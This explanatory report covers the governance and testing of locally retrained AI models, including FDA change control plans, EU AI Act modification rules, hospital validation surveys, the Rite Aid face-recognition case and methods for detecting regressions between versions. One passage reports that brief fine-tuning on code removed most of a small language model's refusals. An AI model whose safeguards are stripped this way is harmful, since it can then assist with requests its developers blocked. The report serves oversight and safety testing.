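There is much less public evidence about local adaptation outside health care. The video researchers largely used public footage, such as YouTube videos and driving datasets, rather than records from customers' cameras. Liveline's performance figures are averages over three plants, so we can't tell from them whether retraining helped one plant and harmed another. Companies rarely publish accuracy at each site before and after an update, the errors that rejected updates would have caused, or a history of which version ran at each site. Two cases of local change are public for unusual reasons. In one, researchers reported a fault in their own evaluation, and in the other, a regulator went to court.

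### A model file that changed during a test

The program Tantular Cyber checks software for security flaws on the user's own computer. Conventional scanners find the flaws, and a language model explains them in Indonesian. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compares language models for this job and reports that the weights behind two of the test runs changed during the comparison.

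The cause was Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. When it first loaded two of the models, it automatically migrated them for compatibility and switched them to new weight files, so only the first requests used the old files. No one had requested a change or retrained the models. The test software had recorded the files' digital fingerprints only at the start, so the original report listed versions that had not produced most of the answers.

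Ghifiardi and Rachman now treat the affected results as exploratory. They did not measure how much the switch altered the models' answers, so the incident shows that a change can go unnoticed, but not whether this one did harm. They now check the fingerprints after each test run and plan to record them for every response. The language model also can't add or remove a security finding, which limits the damage a switch could do.

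Model names didn't reliably identify versions either. "tantular-cyber" had the same weights as the general Tantular model, with different instructions and settings, although its name suggested a specialised version. Under the same settings, the two gave identical outputs.

### Shops that added faces to a shared database

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of shops. The system compared shoppers' faces on camera with a database of people the company suspected of crimes, and alerted staff when a match scored above a set threshold. Shop employees added many of the images, often blurry ones from security cameras or phones. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

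The database changed, and the complaint does not allege that anyone retrained the model. Adding faces can still produce more false alerts. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a shopper's chance of being falsely matched would be about 2% with 20,000 people in the database and about 4% with 40,000.

Because shops shared the database, an image added in one city could cause alerts in another. According to the FTC, a photo that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 triggered more than 1,000 alerts over several months, about 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced over 5,000 alerts, most of them probably false, in shops more than 100 miles from the one that had added the image.

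Low-confidence alerts, which were more likely to be false, were significantly more common in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. The complaint gives no false-match rate for individual shops. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking that rate and had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police because of false matches.

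The FTC proposed a settlement that would ban Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and make it delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them. Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports that the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and had used the technology in a limited number of shops. The case led to a court order, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

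## Who answers for each site's version: rules and surveys

A vendor that supplies a model to 200 sites and retrains each site's copy every quarter produces 800 versions a year. A test report on the base model does not cover any of them. The audit of 100 models described earlier found that fine-tuning can raise or lower safety scores, so the base model's results cannot be treated as a minimum for the retrained versions. If 2% of the new versions had a serious fault, 16 faulty versions would go into use each year, probably at different sites and with different causes.

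The information needed to find those 16 is usually split between three parties.

| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The training method, the base model's test results and a view across sites | What later happened to each site's patients or customers |
| Site | Local data and outcomes, and control over how staff use the model | The base model's training data, often its weights, and other sites' results |
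| Regulator | The original application and any plan for later changes | Test results for each local version |

### Planned changes under US rules

A manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. No vendor could realistically apply 800 times a year. In December 2022, Congress created another route, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In its application for the device, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

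The FDA's guidance on writing a plan is advisory, though the law behind it is binding. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The December 2024 version explains each part of a plan in detail, but a manufacturer writing one now should check the later wording.

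A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them would do together.

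The FDA asks manufacturers to state in the description whether a change will be the same on every device on the market or will differ, for example between clinical sites. If it will differ, they should explain which local conditions justify the difference. They should also say how often they expect to update the device, and whether software will make the changes automatically or a person will review them first.

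One plan could therefore cover all 200 hospitals, and the FDA would then authorise the method that produces the local versions without seeing the versions. The agency recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a promise to retrain whenever performance might improve would probably be too vague. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

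### How the FDA expects manufacturers to test updates

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original helps prevent the build-up of small losses that Feng and colleagues simulated, because a version that falls too far below the original should fail even if it is close to the previous one. Improvements made since the original have less protection. If the plan allows each update to lose one point, a model that had gained ten points could lose them all over ten updates, and every version would still pass.

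The manufacturer also proposes how much performance loss to allow. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients wants to reduce false alarms. It promises to keep sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. A hospital could therefore receive an authorised update that detects instability in slightly fewer patients. That may be worthwhile on a ward where staff have begun to ignore alarms, but the hospital would need to know about it.

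Some advice on test data suits a shared model better than a local one. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. This tests whether a model works in new places, but a version adapted to one hospital also needs a test on patients from that hospital whose data was not used to train it. Small hospitals, like the two rural ones in the Tennessee study, have few patients to divide between training and testing.

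Quarterly updates make testing harder. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop repeated use of the same test set from influencing development. If a vendor tries several versions on the same few hundred patients and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly luck. The alternative is to collect test data from new patients every quarter, which a small hospital may be unable to do.

### The ventilator example

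One of the FDA's scenarios is close to the situation of a vendor with many hospitals. In it, a device recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. The original training data included too few patients with a particular condition, so the manufacturer plans to retrain the model to improve its recommendations for those patients at individual sites.

In the first version of the scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned. It checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and possible harm from wrong settings, using limits fixed in the plan. It then installs the update only at the sites concerned, without needing to apply again, and changes the label to explain how the model accounts for local experience and for how common the condition is there.

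In the second version, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its plan. Even if the retrained model is just as good, the manufacturer must submit a new application before releasing the update, because it did not follow the plan.

This could seriously constrain local adaptation, because hospitals often record outcomes differently. If a plan for a sepsis model specified the Sepsis-3 definition, for example, the vendor could not use the plan to retrain the model at a hospital that could supply only billing codes. But the restriction also prevents a vendor from redefining success at each site until the model passes. A vendor that expects outcome records to differ between sites would do better to describe those differences in the plan.

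A retrained model can also turn out to do more than its plan covers. In the intensive-care example, the FDA imagines that retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged but lets the model predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the existing plan, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

### Failed updates, labels and records

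The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. Examples include failures in data handling or retraining, and results below the agreed pass mark. If a version fails because of a problem in the plan itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the version. Deviations generally make a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek its seizure or a court order. A manufacturer may always decide not to make a planned change, and the FDA does not count that as a deviation.

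The FDA recommends that a device's label state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. It should also explain how users will hear about changes, for example through a version history.

Labels should cover site-specific changes too. A manufacturer can't use one description of local retraining for all its customers, because the FDA warns that a label may be misleading if it describes a change that the user's version does not contain. A manufacturer with 200 local versions would need either separate labels or a label that directs each site to the record for its own version.

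The FDA only asks manufacturers to consider whether users will be able to refuse an update, how staff will see which version produced a result, and whether there will be a plan for returning a device to an earlier version. A hospital that wants these protections should put them in its contract rather than assume that an authorised plan includes them.

The manufacturer must produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but it keeps this in its own records. The FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. If the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, it should include a summary of the updates already made. Until then, the FDA may know little about how the versions differ. It does expect manufacturers to monitor devices in use, and says this monitoring may differ for local and global updates.

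A good plan can require every local version to pass a test that the FDA has examined, which is much better than 800 informal updates. How well this works depends on whether the manufacturer follows the plan and whether the plan's tests suit each site.

### When a US hospital retrains or builds a model

The plan covers changes made by the manufacturer. The FDA mentions that hospital technicians might install an update, and a vendor could give hospital staff other tasks in its protocol. If a vendor included local training like Mass General Brigham's in an authorised plan, it would need to make sure each hospital followed the steps correctly, because a hospital's mistake could become a deviation from the vendor's plan.

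A hospital that fine-tunes a device on its own initiative can't rely on the vendor's plan, because the FDA authorised a particular way of changing the device and the hospital has used a different one. Moving an alert threshold within the vendor's limits is probably different, since the FDA reviewed the adjustable threshold as part of the product.

It is less clear when a hospital becomes a manufacturer. Under the FDA's separate policy on device software, licensed practitioners do not count as manufacturers if they make or alter an app solely for their own professional practice and do not promote it to others. A doctor who adjusts a tool for one clinic fits that description well, but a health system that trains a model and runs it in nine hospitals fits it less well. A health system that sold its model to another would fall outside the exception.

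The FDA also does not have authority over every model in a hospital. US law excludes some software functions from the definition of a medical device, and a model that predicts missed appointments would not normally count as a device. For software outside FDA review, the hospital may be the only body that checks a new version before staff use it. The hospital can still use a change control plan as a template and write down the permitted changes, tests and pass marks before it retrains the model.

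### When Europe treats a new version as a new system

The EU's AI Act covers models in all sectors, but its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. A factory model that only checks carpet colour would probably not be high-risk, but one that stops a dangerous machine might be. The Act calls the organisation responsible for supplying a system the provider, and the organisation using it the deployer.

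A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs another after a "substantial modification". CERRE, a Brussels research centre, explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This applies even if the current deployer simply keeps using the modified system, according to the rule's text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

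Systems that keep learning after release have an exception similar to the American one. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes them as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and the first assessment covered them. Quarterly retraining that engineers carry out by hand may not be "learning" in this sense, but it could still avoid a new assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment.

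CERRE tests the definition on an invented retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change to the hiring tool | What it could affect | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, adding staff records and video analysis | Purpose, data and functions | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Which people the tool ranks | Unclear |
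| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Accuracy for different groups of applicants | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Who reaches the shortlist | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool | Overall accuracy | Depends on what the first assessment covered |

The technical size of a change is a poor guide to its legal status. Changing the cut-off needs no new data or code but can decide who gets an interview, while retraining may alter every weight in the model and leave the shortlist much the same. CERRE wants the Commission's planned guidelines to give examples of changes on both sides of the legal threshold, as existing EU guidance does for medical device software.

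CERRE also notes that the provider can choose how broad to make its first assessment. A broad assessment that anticipates retraining at many types of hospital takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later updates. If the assessment is narrow, each later change is more likely to require a new one, which the customer may have to pay for. A hospital buying a model it intends to adapt should therefore ask what the provider's assessment covers.

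### A planned update that changes another system

Testing each model separately can miss how one model affects another. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm limits on the ward afterwards. The limits are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms.

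The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on newer data. The update follows its plan and makes predictions for elderly patients more accurate. Suppose the alarm system treats a risk of 10% or more as high, and the update corrects one patient's risk from 12% to 9%. The new estimate is better, but the patient now gets looser alarm limits. If the developer of the alarm system tested it with the old estimates, it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

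Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and CERRE leaves open who should be responsible in such a case. Only the hospital can see all four systems working together, so it has the best chance of noticing the problem, provided the first vendor announces the update and explains how risk scores will change.

A series of small updates raises a similar difficulty, since each might be too minor to count as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a system's updates together amount to one, though it notes that this would raise compliance costs. It also argues that routine updates should stay outside the rule, because a strict reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported the series in which the paper appeared, and such companies would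 benefit from a narrow rule, though the paper says that its views are the author's own. The concern about discouraging updates is reasonable because local adaptation often improves accuracy, but the periodic check would be a valuable safeguard.

### When a user takes on the provider's duties

According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a hospital or shop becomes the provider of a system it bought if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. It then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The Act also covers systems that an organisation builds and puts into service for its own use.

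Giving a model a new purpose can have this effect without any training. In another of CERRE's examples, a company writes instructions that make a general-purpose language model rank job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If its staff only ask a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves, it is less clear whether the company becomes a provider.

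The original provider must help the new one by supplying information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the organisation that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor might therefore send an update to 200 sites without knowing that one of them has retrained its copy. The update could erase the local changes or combine with them in untested ways. Until the law settles this, a contract can require each side to notify the other.

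### The new European dates

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
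- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). EU medical device law has its own rules on software changes, so hospital models are still regulated in the meantime.

The high-risk duties generally apply to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This rule could discourage useful maintenance. A private hospital might avoid the new duties by leaving an ageing model alone, but become subject to them if it retrained the model to restore its accuracy. This depends largely on whether regulators treat ordinary retraining as a significant change in design.

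### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The Act sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these companies must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models. A site that fine-tunes such a model can become the provider of the changed version only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

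Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), regulators will assume a modification is a significant change if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the site can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as the threshold for models that pose systemic risks, and a third of 10²³ for others.

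Hardly any site will come near this limit. Full fine-tuning needs about as much computing per token as the original training, so if a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, a site would have to train it on another 5 trillion to reach a third. A collection of 5,000 records with 1,000 tokens each contains 5 million tokens, one-millionth of what the site would need. If the site didn't know how much computing the original training used, the lower fallback limit would still allow roughly 700 billion tokens.

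The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how far its behaviour has changed. In the SafeTune experiments, a short training run on code removed most of one small model's refusals. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge report that they have seen fine-tuning quickly and materially change what a model can do, even with fairly little data. They advise companies to consider the effect of a change as well as the computing it used. Falling below the computing threshold is no evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe, although the threshold is easy to calculate and spares small users a great deal of paperwork.

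According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines seem to leave the original provider responsible for modifications below the threshold. This does not apply if the site puts the modified model on the market under its own name. The developer of a model that anyone can download may therefore remain formally responsible for thousands of versions it has never seen, though in practice its documentation will describe only the model it released.

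A site that fine-tunes a model only for internal use should usually be exempt from the general-purpose duties, but CERRE warns that the conditions are vague. They include that the model must not be essential to a service for outsiders and that its use must not affect people's rights. A model's use may also change over time, for example from sorting internal documents to helping answer customers.

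These computing limits do not affect the high-risk rules. A hospital that fine-tunes a small language model and uses it for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing the fine-tuning used.

### The United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which regulates medical AI mainly through its medical device rules. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles do not create a legal exemption like the one Congress created.

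Since June 2025, medical device manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to collect and assess evidence about their products in use. This gives a vendor a reason to ask hospitals for results from their local versions of a model, but the vendor depends on the hospitals for records of what happened to patients.

### How many US hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their records software. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

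A later federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, roughly four in five evaluated it for accuracy and three in four for bias. The two analyses may have counted partial testing differently, so the difference in their results is weak evidence that testing increased.

Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital that tested a model once, before installing it, could truthfully say that it had evaluated the model for accuracy, even though the result would no longer apply after the model was retrained. Better survey questions for local adaptation would be whether the hospital tests every new version before staff use it and whether anyone can stop a version that fails.

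The lower figures for bias testing are also a concern, because adaptation can help the average patient while harming a small group. Testing for this is harder than testing overall accuracy, because a hospital needs reliable records of who belongs to each group and enough outcomes within each one. Some hospitals may have skipped the test because they could not do it properly.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The hospitals that rely most on a vendor may therefore be the least able to check the models it supplies.

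### Vendor or site?

The argument for making vendors responsible is that they choose the training method, decide what sites can change, and profit from every installation. A vendor with 200 sites can also see when one version behaves differently from the rest, while the staff at that site have nothing to compare theirs with. The vendor can spread the cost of a good test over all 200 customers, many of which have no statisticians. US rules on planned changes largely follow this reasoning by holding the manufacturer to its own protocol.

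But a vendor needs to know the outcomes to measure accuracy, and it may define them in a way that makes its product look better. The gap between Epic's and the University of Michigan's figures for the first sepsis model shows how much the definition can matter. If a vendor writes the test, runs it and keeps the results in its own files, there is little to stop it from judging its product too generously.

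The argument for making sites responsible is that much of a model's performance depends on local decisions. With Epic's second sepsis model, for example, hospitals needed very different alert thresholds, and a rule for silencing repeat alerts could make the alerts much less useful. The vendor can't choose these settings well from a distance, and the hospital has a duty to its patients regardless of the contract. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before use, which also requires the site's cooperation.

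If everything were left to the sites, they would repeat the same work 200 times, and the smallest sites would do it worst. Sites might also have to test a model whose weights and training data they are not allowed to see. If every version had the same fault, each hospital might blame its own patients or records, and nobody would find the shared cause.

Under European law, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes on responsibility for it. This rule is fairly clear when a hospital fine-tunes a model alone, but less so when a vendor designs the training procedure, the hospital supplies the records and a member of its staff starts the program. In that case, each party can argue that the other made the decisive contribution.

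The most practical division of responsibility gives each party the tasks it can do. The vendor writes the test and sets the pass mark before training, then compares results across sites. The site runs the test on patients whose records it has kept out of training, and has the right to refuse the update. Both record the same version number, so that a later complaint can be traced to the model that produced the result. Small hospitals would need outside help, perhaps through the joint monitoring that Davis and colleagues propose. The regulator could then get the test results for any of the 800 versions on request.

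## Monitoring and re-validation: what each check can detect

Suppose a hospital admits 15,000 patients a year, 3.3% of whom have sepsis, and its staff complain that more of the sepsis alerts are false than a year ago. The vendor offers to retrain the model on the hospital's recent records. The hospital and the vendor can run checks before and after the new version goes into use. Researchers have tested some of these checks on real data, but others are only proposals.

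### Does the model need new weights?

When a model's measured performance drops, the cause may not be the model itself. Davis and colleagues followed a Vanderbilt model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts in the next 30 days. During its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients had such an outcome. In February 2021 the figure abruptly fell to one in 136, because the hospital had begun running the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still one in 22, so there was little for retraining to fix. Accuracy can also drop when a software change alters how an input reaches the model, in which case the data feed needs correcting.

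If neither has happened, the hospital can check which measure has got worse. Recalibration or a new threshold should be enough if only the predicted risks are off, but not if the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk. Many teams routinely retrain on recent patients, but Davis and colleagues cite research suggesting this may improve accuracy no more than recalibration does. Statistical procedures can compare several kinds of update on the same patients and identify the one that most improves accuracy. They test whether a gain is larger than chance would explain, but not whether it matters to patients or makes the model good enough to use.

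Recalibration sometimes helps very little. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a blood-pressure model that did well in internal tests but failed on data from other hospitals. Recalibration raised its R² on that data only from −0.170 to 0.024, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The paper attributes the failure to differences in patients and in how hospitals take measurements, which adjusting the model's output could not correct.

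Some models, such as those used as benchmarks, should not be adapted to individual sites. A hospital may use a benchmark to see whether it has more readmissions than expected for patients like its own. If every hospital recalibrated the benchmark to its own results, even one with far too many readmissions would appear to have the expected number. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend maintaining benchmarks centrally and reserving local updates for tools that guide the care of individual patients.

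The hospital may also lack permission to change the model, since some licences forbid even recalibration. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that a hospital can stop using a medical device that performs badly but needs the manufacturer to fine-tune it.

### Testing each version where it will run

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that a hospital needs its own test when a vendor retrains a model whose ranking has worsened. Researchers usually rely on external validation, which tests a model on data from one or a few places that did not supply its training data. Youssef and colleagues think this is too little evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital, especially when its inputs reflect how staff work. They would question how a readmission model could do equally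 well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

One paper proposes recurring local validation, in which each site tests a model before using it and again at intervals. The site first tests the model on past records, then runs it silently on current patients and fine-tunes it on the data it collects. Technology companies already test live models this way, but the paper argues for the procedure without comparing hospitals that do and don't follow it. Hospitals would also face a practical problem, because a model fine-tuned on patients from the silent period has to be tested on different patients.

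Hellmeier and colleagues turn the idea into a more detailed procedure. A manufacturer first tests the base model on at least one outside group of patients and has it certified. Each hospital then tests it on local records and, where feasible, the manufacturer fine-tunes it. Three kinds of trigger start another round:

- a fixed schedule, with frequent tests at first and fewer once the hospital knows how quickly conditions change
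- an event that clinicians report, such as a safety incident or a new treatment procedure
- an alarm from software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs

The procedure requires that hospitals can collect confirmed outcomes without much manual work. Hellmeier and colleagues use Epic's first sepsis model to show why the procedure might help, but they did not test it on that model. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with x-cardiac, a Berlin device company.

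Other researchers defend external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) cites an independent test of the Framingham heart-risk score, which UK guidance recommended at the time. The test showed that the score systematically misstated risk and brought no net benefit at the thresholds doctors were using. A large external test can therefore expose a fault that affects every site but that each site might have too little data to detect. The paper also warns that a test on a small or unrepresentative sample can mislead, which applies to local tests too.

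A model with hundreds of local versions still needs external validation, although *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of Youssef and colleagues' argument, suggests that it may not be necessary. An external test of the base model can find shared faults before they reach 200 sites, while a local test can find a poor fit with one site's patients or records. Hellmeier and colleagues' procedure includes both.

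### Cases that the old version got right

A vendor can also give every site the same fixed set of stored cases. Testing on this set separates changes in the model from changes in the data and lets the vendor spot a local version that behaves differently from the rest. The set can include rare conditions that a hospital hasn't seen for a year. It can't show whether a version suits the hospital's current patients, so the hospital needs a recent local set as well.

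A fixed set can also reveal changes in a model that a vendor hosts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may reflect randomness in the model's output rather than an update.

Each new version should be compared with both the version in use and the original, because small losses can add up over several updates even when each update passes a comparison with the version before it. Average scores are not enough for these comparisons. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

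Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one on 910. The new version may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 40. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but 4% of the cases have gone from right to wrong. If 25 of the 40 new errors involve patients over 80, the update may have harmed that group without this showing in the overall accuracy. With 50 gains and 40 losses, the overall improvement could also easily be due to chance.

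*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined whether it was possible to predict which cases would flip in six updates of open language models. In one update, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 changed the answer to the howler monkey. The flips were not simply the questions that were hardest for the old model, and the best predictor varied with the type of task. The updates were new releases from developers rather than local fine-tuning, but the results suggest that a site should rerun its whole test set instead of only the cases it expects to flip.

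Developers can reduce negative flips as well as count them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several methods. One trains the new model partly to imitate the old one, sometimes with a fixed limit on the share of negative flips. Another chooses between the old and new models' answers case by case, which requires maintaining both models. Counting negative flips requires known correct answers. Without them, a site can still count how many outputs changed and ask a clinician to read a sample.

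### How many cases a test needs

The hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases the new version catches. If the true sensitivity is about 80% and the hospital wants a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points, the number of true cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

At a sepsis rate of 3.3%, finding 246 cases takes about 7,450 admissions, or roughly six months at this hospital. If the vendor retrains the model every quarter, each version will be in use for only about 124 cases, and the margin will be 7 points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, reaching a 5-point margin would take five years of admissions.

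Detecting a fall in the share of cases caught is harder than estimating that share for one version. Suppose the old version catches 80% of cases and the new one 75%. If the hospital tests each version on different patients, it needs about 1,090 true cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both versions on the same patients takes far fewer, about 340 if 8% of all cases are caught only by the old version and 3% only by the new one. Collecting 340 cases would still take this hospital eight months.

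*Tutorial*, a guide to research on predicting blood clots, advises against validating a model on fewer than 100 events. With 100 events, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Calibration and AUROC have their own sample-size requirements. Davis and colleagues refer hospitals to sample-size methods by Riley's group, which published on the subject again in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024).

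### What small sites can do

A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would see about 66 sepsis cases, so collecting 246 would take almost four years. The American Hospital Association warns in *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) that many rural hospitals lack the patients, expertise and money to adapt outside models or maintain them. NHS staff and others interviewed for Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* doubted that every health setting could sustain the work, including the clinician time it requires. New guidance tells US hospitals to validate models on local patients, but legal scholars writing in JAMA think this may be only an aspiration for many hospitals, according to OR Manager (2025).

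Pooling results across sites works well for detecting faults that the sites share. Twenty hospitals with 13 sepsis cases each have 260 between them, enough to estimate average sensitivity to within about 5 points. But if 19 of their local versions catch 82% of cases and the twentieth catches 40%, the average is still about 80%. The hospitals would therefore also need to check each site's result, though 13 cases can reveal only a very large failure.

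If small hospitals share one version of a model, as the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham do with their sepsis model, all their cases count towards a test of the same weights. They give up some local fit, but this may matter little if none of them has enough data to retrain a model reliably. A small site can also keep the weights unchanged and adjust only the threshold.

Some checks, such as monitoring the alert rate, need no sepsis cases. If the model flags 10% of 2,000 admissions, the hospital can estimate the alert rate to within about 1.3 percentage points, so a jump from 10% to 15% after an update would be clear. The alert rate can't show whether the extra alerts are correct, but a jump can prompt someone to review them.

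### Running the new version silently

Before staff see the new version's alerts, the hospital can run it silently beside the old one on the same live patients. Hospitals have done this, including the four health systems that ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model. A silent run can reveal missing inputs, late laboratory results and too many alerts, which a test on tidy historical records may miss. Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can also compare the two versions' accuracy on the same patients, which is the less demanding of the two comparisons worked out above.

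The comparison is imperfect because staff are still acting on the old version's alerts, which changes the outcomes. A silent run also can't show how staff would respond to the new alerts. Youssef and colleagues think a main advantage of local validation is that it can assess how useful a model is and how much it disrupts staff's work, but the hospital can measure these only after the alerts go live.

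If a new version is better, patients miss the benefit while it is being validated. Participants in a research roundtable, reported in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), agreed that models need testing before use, but noted that validation can take years if a model predicts events far in the future. They suggested that in some cases a hospital could start using a promising model while still measuring its performance. They recommended a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of sites or wards switch to the model at different times and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

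### Staged rollout, version records and rollback

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) sets out a fuller release process for federated learning between hospitals. Each hospital first tests the new shared model on its own patients. A small group of pilot hospitals then uses it before the others. If performance drops, drift increases or a privacy safeguard fails, the hospitals return to the last approved version. Gorkhali and Shrestha based the process on a review of earlier research and left testing it in real hospitals to future work.

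A pilot is good at finding faults that every site shares, such as a programming error in the update, but much worse at finding faults in individual local versions. Suppose four of 200 versions have a serious fault of their own. If the vendor picks ten pilot sites at random, there is about an 81% chance that the pilot includes none of the four. A successful pilot elsewhere therefore can't replace a local test when the vendor retrains separately for each site.

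Gorkhali and Shrestha want the record of each training round to contain:

- the model version and the hospitals that took part
- the software version and training settings
- the privacy settings and the method of combining the hospitals' updates
- each hospital's test results and whether anyone approved the release

They also want a version number for the software that prepares each hospital's data. If one hospital starts recording a laboratory result in different units and its software converts them incorrectly, the model will behave differently there even though its weights are the same everywhere. A log of model files alone would not show the cause. For a separately adapted model, the record should also include the alert threshold and any period of silence after an alert.

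Rollback depends on the same records, because restoring the old weights won't restore the old behaviour if the threshold or the data feed has changed since. The SafeTune library from Seth and colleagues packages each repaired language model as a numbered version that a site can later restore, and releases it only if it passes set safety thresholds.

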